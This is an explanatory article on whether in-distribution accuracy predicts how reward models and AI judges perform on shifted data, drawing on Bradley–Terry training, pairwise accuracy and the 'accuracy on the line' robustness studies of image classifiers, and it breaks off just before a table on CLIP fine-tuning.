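# Does held-out accuracy predict how reward models and AI judges perform on new data?

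## Reward models, AI judges and how their accuracy is measured

A reward model reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward, which should be higher for better answers. An AI judge is a language model instructed, or trained further, to grade answers or pick the better of two. Developers use both kinds of evaluator in place of human annotators, who are slower and cost more. Developers usually decide whether to trust an evaluator by its accuracy on held-out examples, which come from the same source as its training examples but were not used in training. The data is different in use, because people ask about other topics, newer language models write differently, and other annotators may want something else from an answer. Testing is needed to show whether held-out accuracy is still informative about this new data.

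### How a reward model learns from preferences

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, often by adding a final layer that outputs one number. The training data are records of choices. Each record holds a prompt $x$, the answer $y^+$ that an annotator preferred and the answer $y^-$ that the annotator rejected. Nobody tells the model what score either answer deserves. The link between scores and choices comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, write it in its standard form, where $r(x,y)$ is the reward:

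$$p(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a 50% probability that the annotator prefers $y^+$. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. Training adjusts the model to minimise the average negative logarithm of this probability over the $N$ recorded choices:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^+) - r(x_i,y_i^-)\big)$$

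A pair in which the preferred answer leads by one point adds 0.31 to the sum, and a pair in which it trails by one point adds 1.31, so the penalty is greatest where the model is most wrong. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding five points to the score of every answer to a given prompt would not change the sum. A reward of 3.2 therefore has no meaning by itself, and the training gives no direct support for comparing scores across prompts.

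The scores are then used mainly in two stages, which *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) calls post-training and inference. In post-training, a language model (the policy) writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. At inference, a system can sample N answers and keep the one with the highest score, which is called best-of-N. Both uses favour high-scoring answers, including those the reward model overrates. Optimising too hard for the score can lead to overoptimisation, where scores keep rising but true quality does not.

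### AI judges, and what "in-distribution" means for them

In the most common set-up, a judge receives a question and two answers and returns a verdict, sometimes with a written explanation. According to Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, the method began with simply prompting capable models. Those judges favoured certain styles, longer answers, or answers in a particular position, so later work fine-tuned specialised judges on examples with known verdicts. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) lists three formats: pointwise judging (one answer at a time), pairwise judging and listwise judging. It gives automatic model evaluation and learning from AI feedback as uses of pairwise judging. Judges of all these kinds are checked against human judgments, and *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) describes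 agreement with those judgments as a central requirement.

For a reward model or a fine-tuned judge, in-distribution (ID) data come from the same source as the training set. Le and colleagues, for example, use the held-out split of the training dataset as the ID test and treat other preference datasets as out-of-distribution (OOD). A judge that is prompted but not fine-tuned has no such training set, and the person writing the prompt rarely knows what text its language model was trained on. The sensible counterpart to ID data is then the set used to validate the judge against human labels.

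Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how much depends on that set. They consider a judge that marks single answers as correct or incorrect. Its sensitivity $q_1$ is the share of correct answers that it accepts, and its specificity $q_0$ is the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. If a model's true accuracy is $\theta$, the judge will on average report

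$$\mathbb{E}[\hat p] = (q_0 + q_1 - 1)\,\theta + (1 - q_0).$$

In the paper's example, a judge has $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.7$. A model that is right half the time then appears to be right 60% of the time, and one that is right 90% of the time appears to be right 84% of the time. Anyone who learns the two rates from human labels on a calibration set can invert the formula to recover $\theta$. The correction still works if the share of correct answers changes, but not if $q_0$ or $q_1$ changes.

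A judge's accuracy can change a lot depending on which model's answers it grades. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured judge quality by $J = q_0 + q_1 - 1$, which is 0 for a judge whose verdicts carry no information and 1 for a perfect one. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, the judge Gemma 4 31B had a $J$ of 0.53 on answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.18 on answers by Gemma 3 12B. Reusing one model's calibration for both gave a confident verdict for the wrong model. A statement that a prompted judge "works on biology questions" is therefore incomplete unless it includes which model's answers were judged.

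### Pairwise accuracy

The standard measure for evaluators that compare answers is pairwise accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which the evaluator ranks the preferred answer higher. Razin and colleagues give half credit for a tie. Here is an invented example with four pairs.

| Pair | Score of preferred answer | Score of rejected answer | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.3 | −1.5 | 1 |
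| 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | ½ |

The total is 2.5 out of 4, or 62.5%. Guessing would earn 50% on average. Conventions vary a little. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) requires a strictly higher score, so the same four pairs would score 50%.

Pairwise accuracy doesn't measure the size of a mistake. If the rejected answer in pair 3 had scored 10.8 instead of 1.0, accuracy would still be 62.5%, but the average Bradley–Terry loss would rise from 0.48 to 2.78. This matters for best-of-N because a single bad answer will be selected if its score is inflated enough.

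A pairwise judge gives verdicts, not scores, so its accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the labels. Some judges favour whichever answer comes first (or second), so Singh and colleagues use "consistent accuracy", a variant that takes the order of the answers into account.

### Prompts, answers and labelling rules can each change

"New data" covers several different situations. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, describe how a preference dataset comes about as a product of three distributions. With $p$ for the prompt, $r_A$ and $r_B$ for the two answers and $y$ for the label:

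$$\Pr(p)\cdot \Pr(r_A, r_B \mid p)\cdot \Pr(y \mid r_A, r_B, p)$$

Any of the three factors can shift. Prompts shift, for example, when a developer trains a reward model on questions from one domain and uses it to label answers in another. Answers shift when a different model writes them. They also shift when the policy changes during training, as *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) points out. This shift is hard to avoid because training is meant to change the policy's answers.

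LeVine and colleagues separated the effect of changing the prompts from the effect of changing the answers. They tested a reward model whose training data included English summaries with human preferences, translating the texts to be summarised (the prompts), the summaries (the answers) or both into French, Spanish and German. Pairwise accuracy was 72.3% with everything in English, 70.3% with translated prompts, 65.7% with translated answers and 64.4% with both. The exact numbers deserve little weight because they come from one older reward model and a rather artificial shift. Still, the experiment shows that similarity between new prompts and training prompts is weak reassurance when the answers differ from those in training.

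When the prompts or answers are new, the standard stays fixed, though the evaluator may fail to apply it. A change in the labelling rule changes which answer is correct, so two annotator groups can prefer opposite answers in the same pair. Movva and colleagues found such conflicts between widely used datasets. In HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, complying with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered an answer's win rate by 14 points. On LMArena, a public site where visitors vote between two models' answers, refusing a request lowered the win rate by 31 points.

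They then trained a reward model on the LMArena votes and tested it on the safety part of RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. It scored 8.9%, where guessing would give 25%. The model had probably learned the voters' dislike of refusals and applied it to a test that rewards refusals, since confusion alone would not put the score so far below chance. When they reversed the labels on the 1,000 training pairs that showed this dislike most strongly, the safety score rose to 46.2% and performance on the rest of the benchmark held steady, which supports this explanation.

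Research on image classifiers can largely avoid this problem. Taori, Dave and colleagues (*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, 2020) deliberately chose test sets whose labels people had reviewed, so that an ideal classifier's accuracy would not drop substantially between them. There is no such guarantee for preference data. When Le and colleagues move a reward model from one helpfulness dataset to another, the prompts, the style of the answers, the annotation procedure and the annotators' policy may all differ, so a drop in accuracy mixes real errors with disagreement between two groups of people.

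### Three questions about accuracy on new data

Asking whether an evaluator "generalises" can mean three things: whether its out-of-distribution accuracy stays high, whether in-distribution accuracy predicts out-of-distribution accuracy across many models, and whether the ranking of the models stays the same. The answer can be yes to one question and no to another, as these invented accuracies for three reward models on three new test sets show.

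| | ID accuracy | New set A | New set B | New set C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 70% | 55% | 84% | 56% |
| Model 2 | 80% | 61% | 82% | 57% |
| Model 3 | 90% | 67% | 80% | 85% |

On set A, every model is much less accurate than on the held-out data, but the ranking is the same and the results lie on a straight line when plotted against held-out accuracy. On set B, accuracy is high and the results again lie exactly on a line, but it slopes downwards, so the model with the best held-out score performs worst. On set C, the ranking is the same as on the held-out data, but the results don't lie on a line. A line through models 1 and 3 would put model 2 at about 70%, but it scores 57%.

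Which question matters depends on the decision. Before deploying a particular reward model, a user needs to know how accurate it will be on the new data. To choose between candidates, a user needs only their ranking. A close fit between ID accuracy and accuracy on new data across a wide range of models may not show which candidate is better, because two candidates half a point apart on ID data can easily rank in the opposite order on new data. Prediction matters most to someone who has ID scores for a new model but no labels for the new data.

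### The probit scale, effective robustness and relative robustness

For many image classifiers, OOD accuracy follows ID accuracy along a nearly straight line, even where it is much lower. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) plots these trends on the probit scale, which replaces each accuracy $a$ by $\Phi^{-1}(a)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 99% becomes 2.33. The scale stretches the region near 100%, so the distance from 89% to 99% is more than four times the distance from 50% to 60%. Because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, it can follow a straight line only over a limited range on ordinary axes, and the trends were substantially straighter on the probit scale.

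Given such a trend, one can test whether a model does better on new data than its ID accuracy predicts. Taori and colleagues illustrate the need for this with two models. The first scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, while the second scores 90% and 76%. The second model is slightly better on the shifted data, but its accuracy drops by 14 points and the first model's by only 5. Comparing shifted accuracies alone doesn't show this difference, because the second model began with a higher standard accuracy.

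Their remedy is a baseline function $\beta$, which gives the shifted accuracy that one would expect from an ordinary model with a given standard accuracy. To build it, they fitted a line to models trained on the standard data without any special aim of robustness, using the logit scale, a close relative of the probit. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is its distance from that baseline:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

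Here $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the standard test and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the shifted one. The example does not specify a baseline. If ordinary models that score 80% on the standard test score 68% on the shifted one, and those that score 90% drop to 80%, the first model has an effective robustness of $75 - 68 = +7$ points and the second has $76 - 80 = -4$. Effective robustness depends on the baseline as well as the size of the drop. If ordinary models at 80% instead scored 77% on the shifted test, the first model would be 2 points below the baseline despite its small drop.

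Relative robustness asks a plainer question about an intervention, such as a new training method or new data. If $f$ is the model without the intervention and $f'$ the model with it, then

$$\tau(f') = \mathrm{acc}_2(f') - \mathrm{acc}_2(f).$$

Now suppose someone made the first model by applying an intervention to the second. The intervention raised effective robustness from −4 to +7, but its relative robustness is $75 - 76 = -1$. Accuracy fell by 10 points on familiar data and 1 point on new data, so the untouched model is better on both. Taori and colleagues found a real case among classifiers trained to withstand adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes designed to fool a model. On a test of consistency across neighbouring video frames, the versions built on ResNet50, a common network, had an average effective robustness of +4.3 points and an average relative robustness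 of −8.5.

A model can also have positive relative robustness and zero effective robustness. A larger model, for example, may gain 5 points on new data only because it is more accurate everywhere, which moves it up along the trend. A user who cares only about final accuracy should still take the gain, but the intervention has done nothing about the shift itself, and any other way of reaching the same ID accuracy would probably have worked as well. Taori and colleagues therefore want a useful robustness intervention to have both positive relative robustness ($\tau$), meaning that accuracy on the new data went up, and positive effective robustness ($\rho$), meaning that this accuracy is higher than ID accuracy alone would explain.

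Applying these measures to reward models requires a carefully chosen baseline. Fitting $\beta$ to reward models that all learned from LMArena votes, with a safety benchmark as the shifted test, would give a very low baseline. A reward model trained on HH-RLHF might then score far above it, but this apparent robustness could come entirely from annotators whose judgments of refusals happened to match the benchmark's.

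## Image classifiers whose held-out accuracy predicts accuracy on new data

By the late 2010s, researchers had been comparing image classifiers on the same two test sets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for almost ten years. CIFAR-10 consists of tiny pictures from ten classes, such as frogs, trucks and ships, and ImageNet consists of larger photographs from 1,000 classes. Developers had tuned one model after another to do well on these images, so part of the reported progress might have come from the tuning. Researchers found the linear trends when they tested the models on new images from the same sources to see how much of the progress was real.

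### Rebuilt test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new CIFAR-10 test set for *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), and a broad range of models lost 4 to 10 points of accuracy on it. Their fuller study, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), added ImageNet and repeated the original procedures as exactly as the team could. The new CIFAR-10 images came from Tiny Images, the larger collection behind the original, with the same mix of keywords within each class. Two graduate students on the team took the role of the original student labellers. For ImageNet, the team searched Flickr for photographs from a similar period and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to pick out the images that showed each class. The new test sets contain 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, and the ImageNet set is usually called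 ImageNet-V2.

Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. These drops were too large to be chance, since the margin of error with 10,000 images is about one point. Either the models had overfitted to the old test images, or the new images were somehow different.

One model's results cannot separate these two causes, but the results of many models can. If tuning were to blame, the newest models, with the most tuning behind them, should have gained less on the new test than on the old one. Recht and colleagues found the opposite. In percentage points, their fitted lines were

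$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.69\,\mathrm{acc}_{\text{old}} - 72.7 \quad \text{(CIFAR-10)}, \qquad \mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11\,\mathrm{acc}_{\text{old}} - 20.2 \quad \text{(ImageNet)}.$$

Both slopes are above 1, so each extra point of accuracy on the old test came with more than one extra point on the new one. The ranking hardly changed. AlexNet, an early deep network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0% on ImageNet and stayed in 64th place. The top model on the old images fell from 82.9% to 72.2% and came third on the new ones, nearly tied for first. Tuning to the old test could have lowered every model's accuracy on the new one equally without changing this pattern, and Recht and colleagues could not rule that out.

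Their best clue about the cause of the drop was selection frequency, the share of Mechanical Turk workers who picked an image as an example of its class. They built three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool of photographs and checked all the labels by hand.

| Images in the new test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
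| Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest frequencies in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The models' average accuracy differed by up to 14 points across three new test sets with nearly indistinguishable descriptions. On each of the three, though, the models' accuracy was close to a linear function of their accuracy on the original test set.

### More models and more kinds of new data

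The line had been found on only two test sets, both rebuilt from existing benchmarks, so it might have held only for rebuilt test sets. Taori and colleagues (2020) therefore tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. For ordinary models, the fits on the logit scale had an $r^2$ (the share of the variation in new accuracy that the line accounts for) of 1.00 on ImageNet-V2, 0.95 on ObjectNet, a collection of objects photographed in varied scenes, and 0.95 and 0.83 on still frames from two video collections.

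The 204 models included 86 whose developers had tried to make them robust, for example by training on distorted or adversarial images. Most of these interventions gave little or no effective robustness on natural photographs. Some worked well on artificial distortions, but this barely predicted how well they worked on natural photographs. Effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness to artificial corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks. Only training on larger and more varied data helped on several natural shifts, and even that did not always help.

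On one test set in the study, ImageNet-A, accuracy rose slowly with ImageNet accuracy at first and then steeply. Its makers had built it from photographs that one network, a ResNet-50, got wrong. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance on these photographs. Above that level, each further percentage point on ImageNet came with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. So a test built from one model's failures is hardest for that model and weaker ones, and accuracy can rise very quickly among better models. The same could happen with a reward-model benchmark built from one evaluator's mistakes.

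In 2021 Miller and colleagues extended the comparison to more than 3,000 models and to tasks outside the ImageNet family. These are some of their fits on the probit scale.

| ID data | New data | $R^2$ | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, another rebuilt test set | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes with pictures from ImageNet | 0.991 | 949 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 | 219 |
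| FMoW-WILDS, satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, scored on the worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| YCB-Objects, rendered objects | The same task with altered lighting and textures | 0.975 | 39 |
| iWildCam-WILDS, animals in camera-trap photos | Cameras at other locations, pretrained networks | 0.881 | 66 |
| iWildCam-WILDS | Cameras at other locations, networks trained from scratch | 0.536 | 63 |

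The close fits are more surprising because the models were so different. Nearest-neighbour classifiers, kernel machines and random forests, all older than modern deep learning, fell on the same CIFAR-10 line as recent neural networks.

Miller and colleagues then changed one part of the training setup at a time, using CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2. They varied model size, regularisation and the optimisation method, tested networks after every pass through the training data, and trained on random subsets of 1% to 80% of the images. Each change made models more or less accurate, but the results stayed on the original line, with an $R^2$ of 0.99. A large network stopped early should therefore have about the same accuracy on CIFAR-10.2 as a small one trained to the end, if their accuracy on CIFAR-10 is the same.

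Taori and colleagues found the same on ImageNet. Cutting the number of training images by factors of up to 32, or training on fewer classes, lowered accuracy on both tests but did not change effective robustness. In both studies, more data from the original source only moved models along the line.

An $R^2$ close to 1 can also make a fit look better than it is. Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, refitted the line to 66 of the ImageNet models from the 2019 study. On ordinary axes $R^2$ was 0.988, yet one model lay 4.4 points from the line. The models' accuracies ranged from 21% to 83%, so an error of four points barely lowered $R^2$. On the probit scale $R^2$ rose to 0.998 and the largest error fell to one point.

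### What later work kept

Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, concludes that model rankings carry over between datasets to a surprising degree, but accuracies do not, even when the datasets are similar. His most striking example is *ImageNot* (2024), a dataset of noisy web images with deliberately arbitrary classes, designed to match ImageNet in size but little else. The main network designs of the ImageNet years rank in the same order on both datasets. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) adds that six of these designs gave similar gains on both.

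The ImageNot result supports a different claim from the ImageNet-V2 result, because the networks were trained from scratch on ImageNot. It shows that a network design that works well on one dataset also works well on another. It cannot show how an already trained model will perform on new data, which is what a developer with a trained reward model needs to know.

Researchers still check robustness against ordinary accuracy. *Image-Scale Robustness and Visual Recognition Performance* (2026) compared how network architectures cope with changes in image scale, and found that the main trend followed baseline accuracy. The absolute value of the correlation stayed between 0.86 and 0.91 when any single architecture was left out.

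The definition of "effective robustness" has been less stable. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026), which still tests on ImageNet-V2, uses the term for out-of-distribution accuracy divided by in-distribution accuracy, and notes that this differs from the older definition. In Recht's figures, this ratio is 0.78 for AlexNet and 0.87 for the leading ImageNet model, although neither is far from the common line. A model can therefore appear more robust under the ratio definition merely because it is more accurate.

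Later work has mostly weakened the idea that a linear trend is the normal case. Miller and colleagues had already found no precise trend on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from different hospitals. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) showed that noisy labels can even reverse a trend. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that a linear trend across a whole test set can hide coherent groups of examples where the trend doesn't hold.

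### A Gaussian model that produces the line

Miller and colleagues looked for a setting simple enough to prove that a line must appear. Each example has a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and a list of $d$ numbers $x$, which stands in for an image. In the original distribution $D$,

$$x \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu,\ \sigma^2 I).$$

The two classes form two round clouds of points, centred on $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with the same spread $\sigma$ in every direction. The shifted distribution $D'$ has clouds of the same kind, with a new centre and a new spread:

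$$\mu' = \alpha\mu + \beta\Delta, \qquad \sigma' = \gamma\sigma.$$

An $\alpha$ below 1 brings the clouds closer together and a $\gamma$ above 1 makes each cloud wider, and both make the classes harder to separate. The term $\beta\Delta$ moves the centre a distance $\beta$ in a random direction $\Delta$ in the $d$-dimensional space.

A linear classifier has a list of weights $\theta$ and predicts the sign of $\theta^\top x$. For examples with $y=+1$, this quantity has a normal distribution with mean $\theta^\top\mu$ and standard deviation $\lVert\theta\rVert\sigma$, and the classifier is right whenever it is positive. The other class is a mirror image. Accuracy on the original data is therefore

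$$\mathrm{acc}_D(\theta) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\lVert\theta\rVert\,\sigma}\right).$$

Putting $\mu'$ and $\sigma'$ in place of $\mu$ and $\sigma$ gives the accuracy on the shifted data. Taking the probit of both accuracies then leaves

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{D'}(\theta)) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_D(\theta)) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}.$$

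Without its last term, this is a straight line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$, the same for every classifier. The last term depends on the angle between the classifier's weights and the direction of the shift. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand, so the term is usually small. Theorem 1 makes this precise. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of $\Delta$,

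$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{D'}(\theta)) - \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_D(\theta))\right| \le \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{d}}.$$

This example uses a slope of 0.7 and ignores the error term. An ID accuracy of 90% is 1.28 on the probit scale. Multiplying by 0.7 gives 0.90, which converts back to an OOD accuracy of about 81.5%. The same steps give the other rows.

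| ID accuracy | Predicted OOD accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57.0% | 3.0 points |
| 80% | 72.2% | 7.8 points |
| 90% | 81.5% | 8.5 points |
| 95% | 87.5% | 7.5 points |
| 99% | 94.8% | 4.2 points |

The drop in accuracy differs from row to row, even though the shift is the same for every classifier and none is especially robust. A classifier with 95% accuracy on the original data scores about 6 points higher on the shifted data than one with 90%.

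The size of the error term depends heavily on the number of dimensions, $d$. Miller and colleagues ran a simulation with 100,000 dimensions, a slope of 0.7, $\beta = 0.5$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\sigma \approx 0.032$. Under the theorem, a classifier with 90% ID accuracy would have OOD accuracy between about 78% and 85% with 95% probability. With 1,000 dimensions and the other settings unchanged, the range would be 32% to 99%, which is too wide to be useful. The number of classifiers matters much less. A bound that holds for 1,000 classifiers at once is only about 1.7 times as wide as the bound for one.

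The proof assumes that $\Delta$ is independent of $\theta$. Training only on $D$ guarantees this, because data from $D$ contain no information about the direction of the later shift. Whatever the training method, a shift that is random with respect to the weights can neither help nor hurt the model much, which would explain why so many changes to training leave a model on the line.

The theorem covers only linear classifiers and data that form round clouds, which photographs don't. In the simulation, nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests also followed the line, although the proof does not apply to them. The theoretical line always passes through 50% on both axes, whereas the fits to real test sets need an offset as well as a slope.

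### Three departures from the Gaussian line

Miller and colleagues changed one part of their model at a time to see what would break the trend.

An adversary who knows a classifier's weights $\theta$ can choose a small shift that lowers its accuracy more than a much larger random shift would. In the simulation, Miller and colleagues pointed a shift directly against one classifier's weights. It was only 0.03 times as long as the random shift, but it moved the data about ten times as far along those weights as a random shift typically does. With their settings, a classifier with 90% ID accuracy would fall to about 66% on the shifted data, instead of 81.5% under the random shift, while classifiers with different weights would lose less accuracy. Real adversarial images have a similar effect. Under a standard attack, CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary training classify 0% to 10% of images correctly.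 The best adversarially trained network that Miller and colleagues cite classifies about 65% correctly under attack and 91% correctly when the images are unaltered.

Using a reward model can produce a shift of this kind. Answers picked by best-of-N, or written by a policy trained on the reward model's scores, depend on the reward model's weights. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect the reward model's accuracy on these answers to follow a line fitted to other data.

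**Pretraining data that carry information about the shift.** A model may also have been trained on a third source that resembles $D'$. Its weights then depend on $\Delta$, and it can end up above the line. When Miller and colleagues added 50 or 100 examples from such a source to the training set, OOD accuracy rose and ID accuracy fell. Each amount of extra data seemed to produce its own rough line. A similar effect may explain the two iWildCam fits, since networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different trend from those trained only on camera-trap photos.

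**A change in covariance.** Round clouds have the same spread in every direction, but real data vary far more in some directions than in others. Let the original covariance be a general matrix $\Sigma$, and let the shift add equal noise in all directions. The two probit accuracies are then

$$\frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\sqrt{\theta^\top\Sigma\theta}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\sqrt{\theta^\top\Sigma\theta + \sigma'^2\lVert\theta\rVert^2}}.$$

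Their ratio is the same for every $\theta$ only if $\Sigma$ is a multiple of the identity. In the simulation where it was not, most coordinates had a variance of 0.5, a few had a variance of 0.005, and the shift added 0.125 to each. Suppose two classifiers are both 90% accurate on the original test data. If one relies only on the ordinary coordinates, its noise variance grows by a quarter and its accuracy drops to about 87%. If the other relies only on the low-variance coordinates, its noise variance grows 26-fold and its accuracy drops to about 60%. Regularisation that keeps the weights small can therefore make a classifier more robust to this shift, because it discourages heavy reliance on the low-variance coordinates.

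This case led to a prediction about real photographs. Adding equal, independent noise to every pixel should weaken the trend, while noise with the same covariance as the images should preserve it, because it only multiplies the covariance by a constant. Miller and colleagues tested the same CIFAR-10 models on both kinds of noise. $R^2$ was 0.44 with the independent noise and 0.93 with the matched noise.

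The experiment is the best evidence that the Gaussian model captures something about real classifiers, because the theory's prediction could easily have been wrong. But the model explains only one kind of failure. Simulated fog on the same CIFAR-10 images gives an $R^2$ of 0.990, and Miller and colleagues say their theory does not explain why fog preserves the line when simple noise destroys it.

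### Models that find the same images hard

Another explanation starts from the models' mistakes instead of the shape of the data. Recht and colleagues sketched an early version in 2019. They gave each image a difficulty $\tau$ and each model a skill $s$, and set the probability of a correct answer to $\Phi(s-\tau)$. If difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $v$, a model's probit accuracy is

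$$\frac{s-m}{\sqrt{v+1}}.$$

This is a linear function of skill on any such test set, so its values on two test sets are linearly related. Suppose the difficulties have a variance of 1 and the new images are harder by half a unit on average. A model with 90% accuracy then drops to about 82%, and a model with 70% accuracy drops to about 57%. The better model loses less accuracy, which matches the slopes above 1 in the rebuilt test sets.

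The sketch assumes that all models agree on which images are hard, and Miller and colleagues object that it is unclear what "difficulty" would mean for an actual photograph. Mania and Sra instead measured how often the less accurate of two models is right about an image that the more accurate one gets wrong. They called this the dominance probability. If two models had accuracies of 70% and 80% and their mistakes were unrelated, their dominance probability would be $0.7 \times 0.2 = 14\%$. Among the 66 ImageNet models, it was below 9% for every pair and below 5% for about three quarters of the pairs. The more accurate models got right most of the images that the less accurate ones did, plus some others.

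Suppose three models overlap perfectly, so that each solves every image a weaker one solves. The middle model also solves a batch of images that the weakest doesn't, and the strongest solves a further batch. If both batches are 1.2 times as common in the new data as in the old test, each step to a stronger model gains 1.2 points on the new data for every point on the old test, so the three models lie on a line. Images that all three solve, or that none of them solves, don't affect whether the models lie on a line.

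The argument therefore needs similar mistakes and a shift that doesn't change the frequency of the batches too unevenly. Mania and Sra give an example in which each requirement fails by itself:

- Three perfectly overlapping models score 60%, 70% and 80% on the old data. The shift makes the images added by the middle model four times as common and removes those that only the strongest solves. The new accuracies are 50%, 90% and 90%, and the middle model is 20 points off the line through the other two.
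- Three models have the same old accuracies but unrelated mistakes, and the shift is no larger than the one from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2. The middle model can still end up 16 points off the line. With perfect overlap, it could have been at most 5.5 points off.

The mistakes of real ImageNet models overlap well but not perfectly, and the guarantee for them is looser than the observed fit. If dominance probabilities are at most 5%, three models with 60%, 70% and 80% accuracy must lie within 4.2 points of some line, whereas the real ones lie within one point of the probit line. Similar mistakes can therefore explain why there is a trend, but not all of its precision. Mania and Sra suspect that the probit scale may fit so well partly by luck, since two straight pieces on ordinary axes fit almost as well ($R^2$ = 0.997).

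Their condition is also of limited use for forecasting, because checking the size of the shift requires labels for the new data and every model's results on it. Anyone who has those can plot the accuracies directly. But the dominance probability can be computed from old data alone, and it also applies to reward models, where it is the share of answer pairs that the weaker model ranks correctly and the stronger one ranks incorrectly. A high value would be a reason to be cautious about relying on a trend.

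Mania and Sra could not explain why the classifiers were so similar, but named shared training data and similar model designs as possible reasons. They argued that a new model can depart from the trend by correctly classifying images that are much more common in the new data, or by making different mistakes from earlier models. They guessed that CLIP, which had learned from 400 million captioned images and scored above the ImageNet-V2 trend, made different mistakes.

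## CLIP and other pretrained models that depart from the trend

Most of the accurate ImageNet models that rose above the trend in Taori and colleagues' tests were trained on far more data than ImageNet contains. Their gains on ImageNet-V2 were small. A ResNet152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes rather than the usual 1,000 had an effective robustness of 2.1 points. Several networks trained on a billion Instagram images reached 1.5 points, and one trained on 300 million images from JFT, an internal Google collection, reached 1.1. But a ResNet101 also trained on JFT scored −0.23, so 300 times as much data did not raise its ImageNet-V2 accuracy above what its ImageNet accuracy predicted. Extra data helped much more on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. The highest effective robustness there was 29.1 points, though some models again gained far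 less.

The first model with large effective robustness on many natural shifts at once was CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021.

### Zero-shot classification

CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers $g(x)$, and the other turns a text $s$ into a list $h(s)$ of the same length. Training on captioned images from the web makes the two lists similar when the image and the text belong together and dissimilar when they don't. To classify an image, the user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a lemon", and CLIP picks the class whose caption fits best:

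$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_j\ \langle g(x), h(s_j)\rangle$$

CLIP models can classify images zero-shot, meaning without training on the task's labelled examples. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) report in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* that these models lose about 6 points of accuracy between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, half the usual drop.

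### Fine-tuning brings the model back to the line

Zero-shot CLIP is less accurate on ImageNet than the best models trained for it, so a developer would normally fine-tune it. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of fine-tuning on one of the larger CLIP models. The last row of the table shows their own method, WiSE-FT, explained below.

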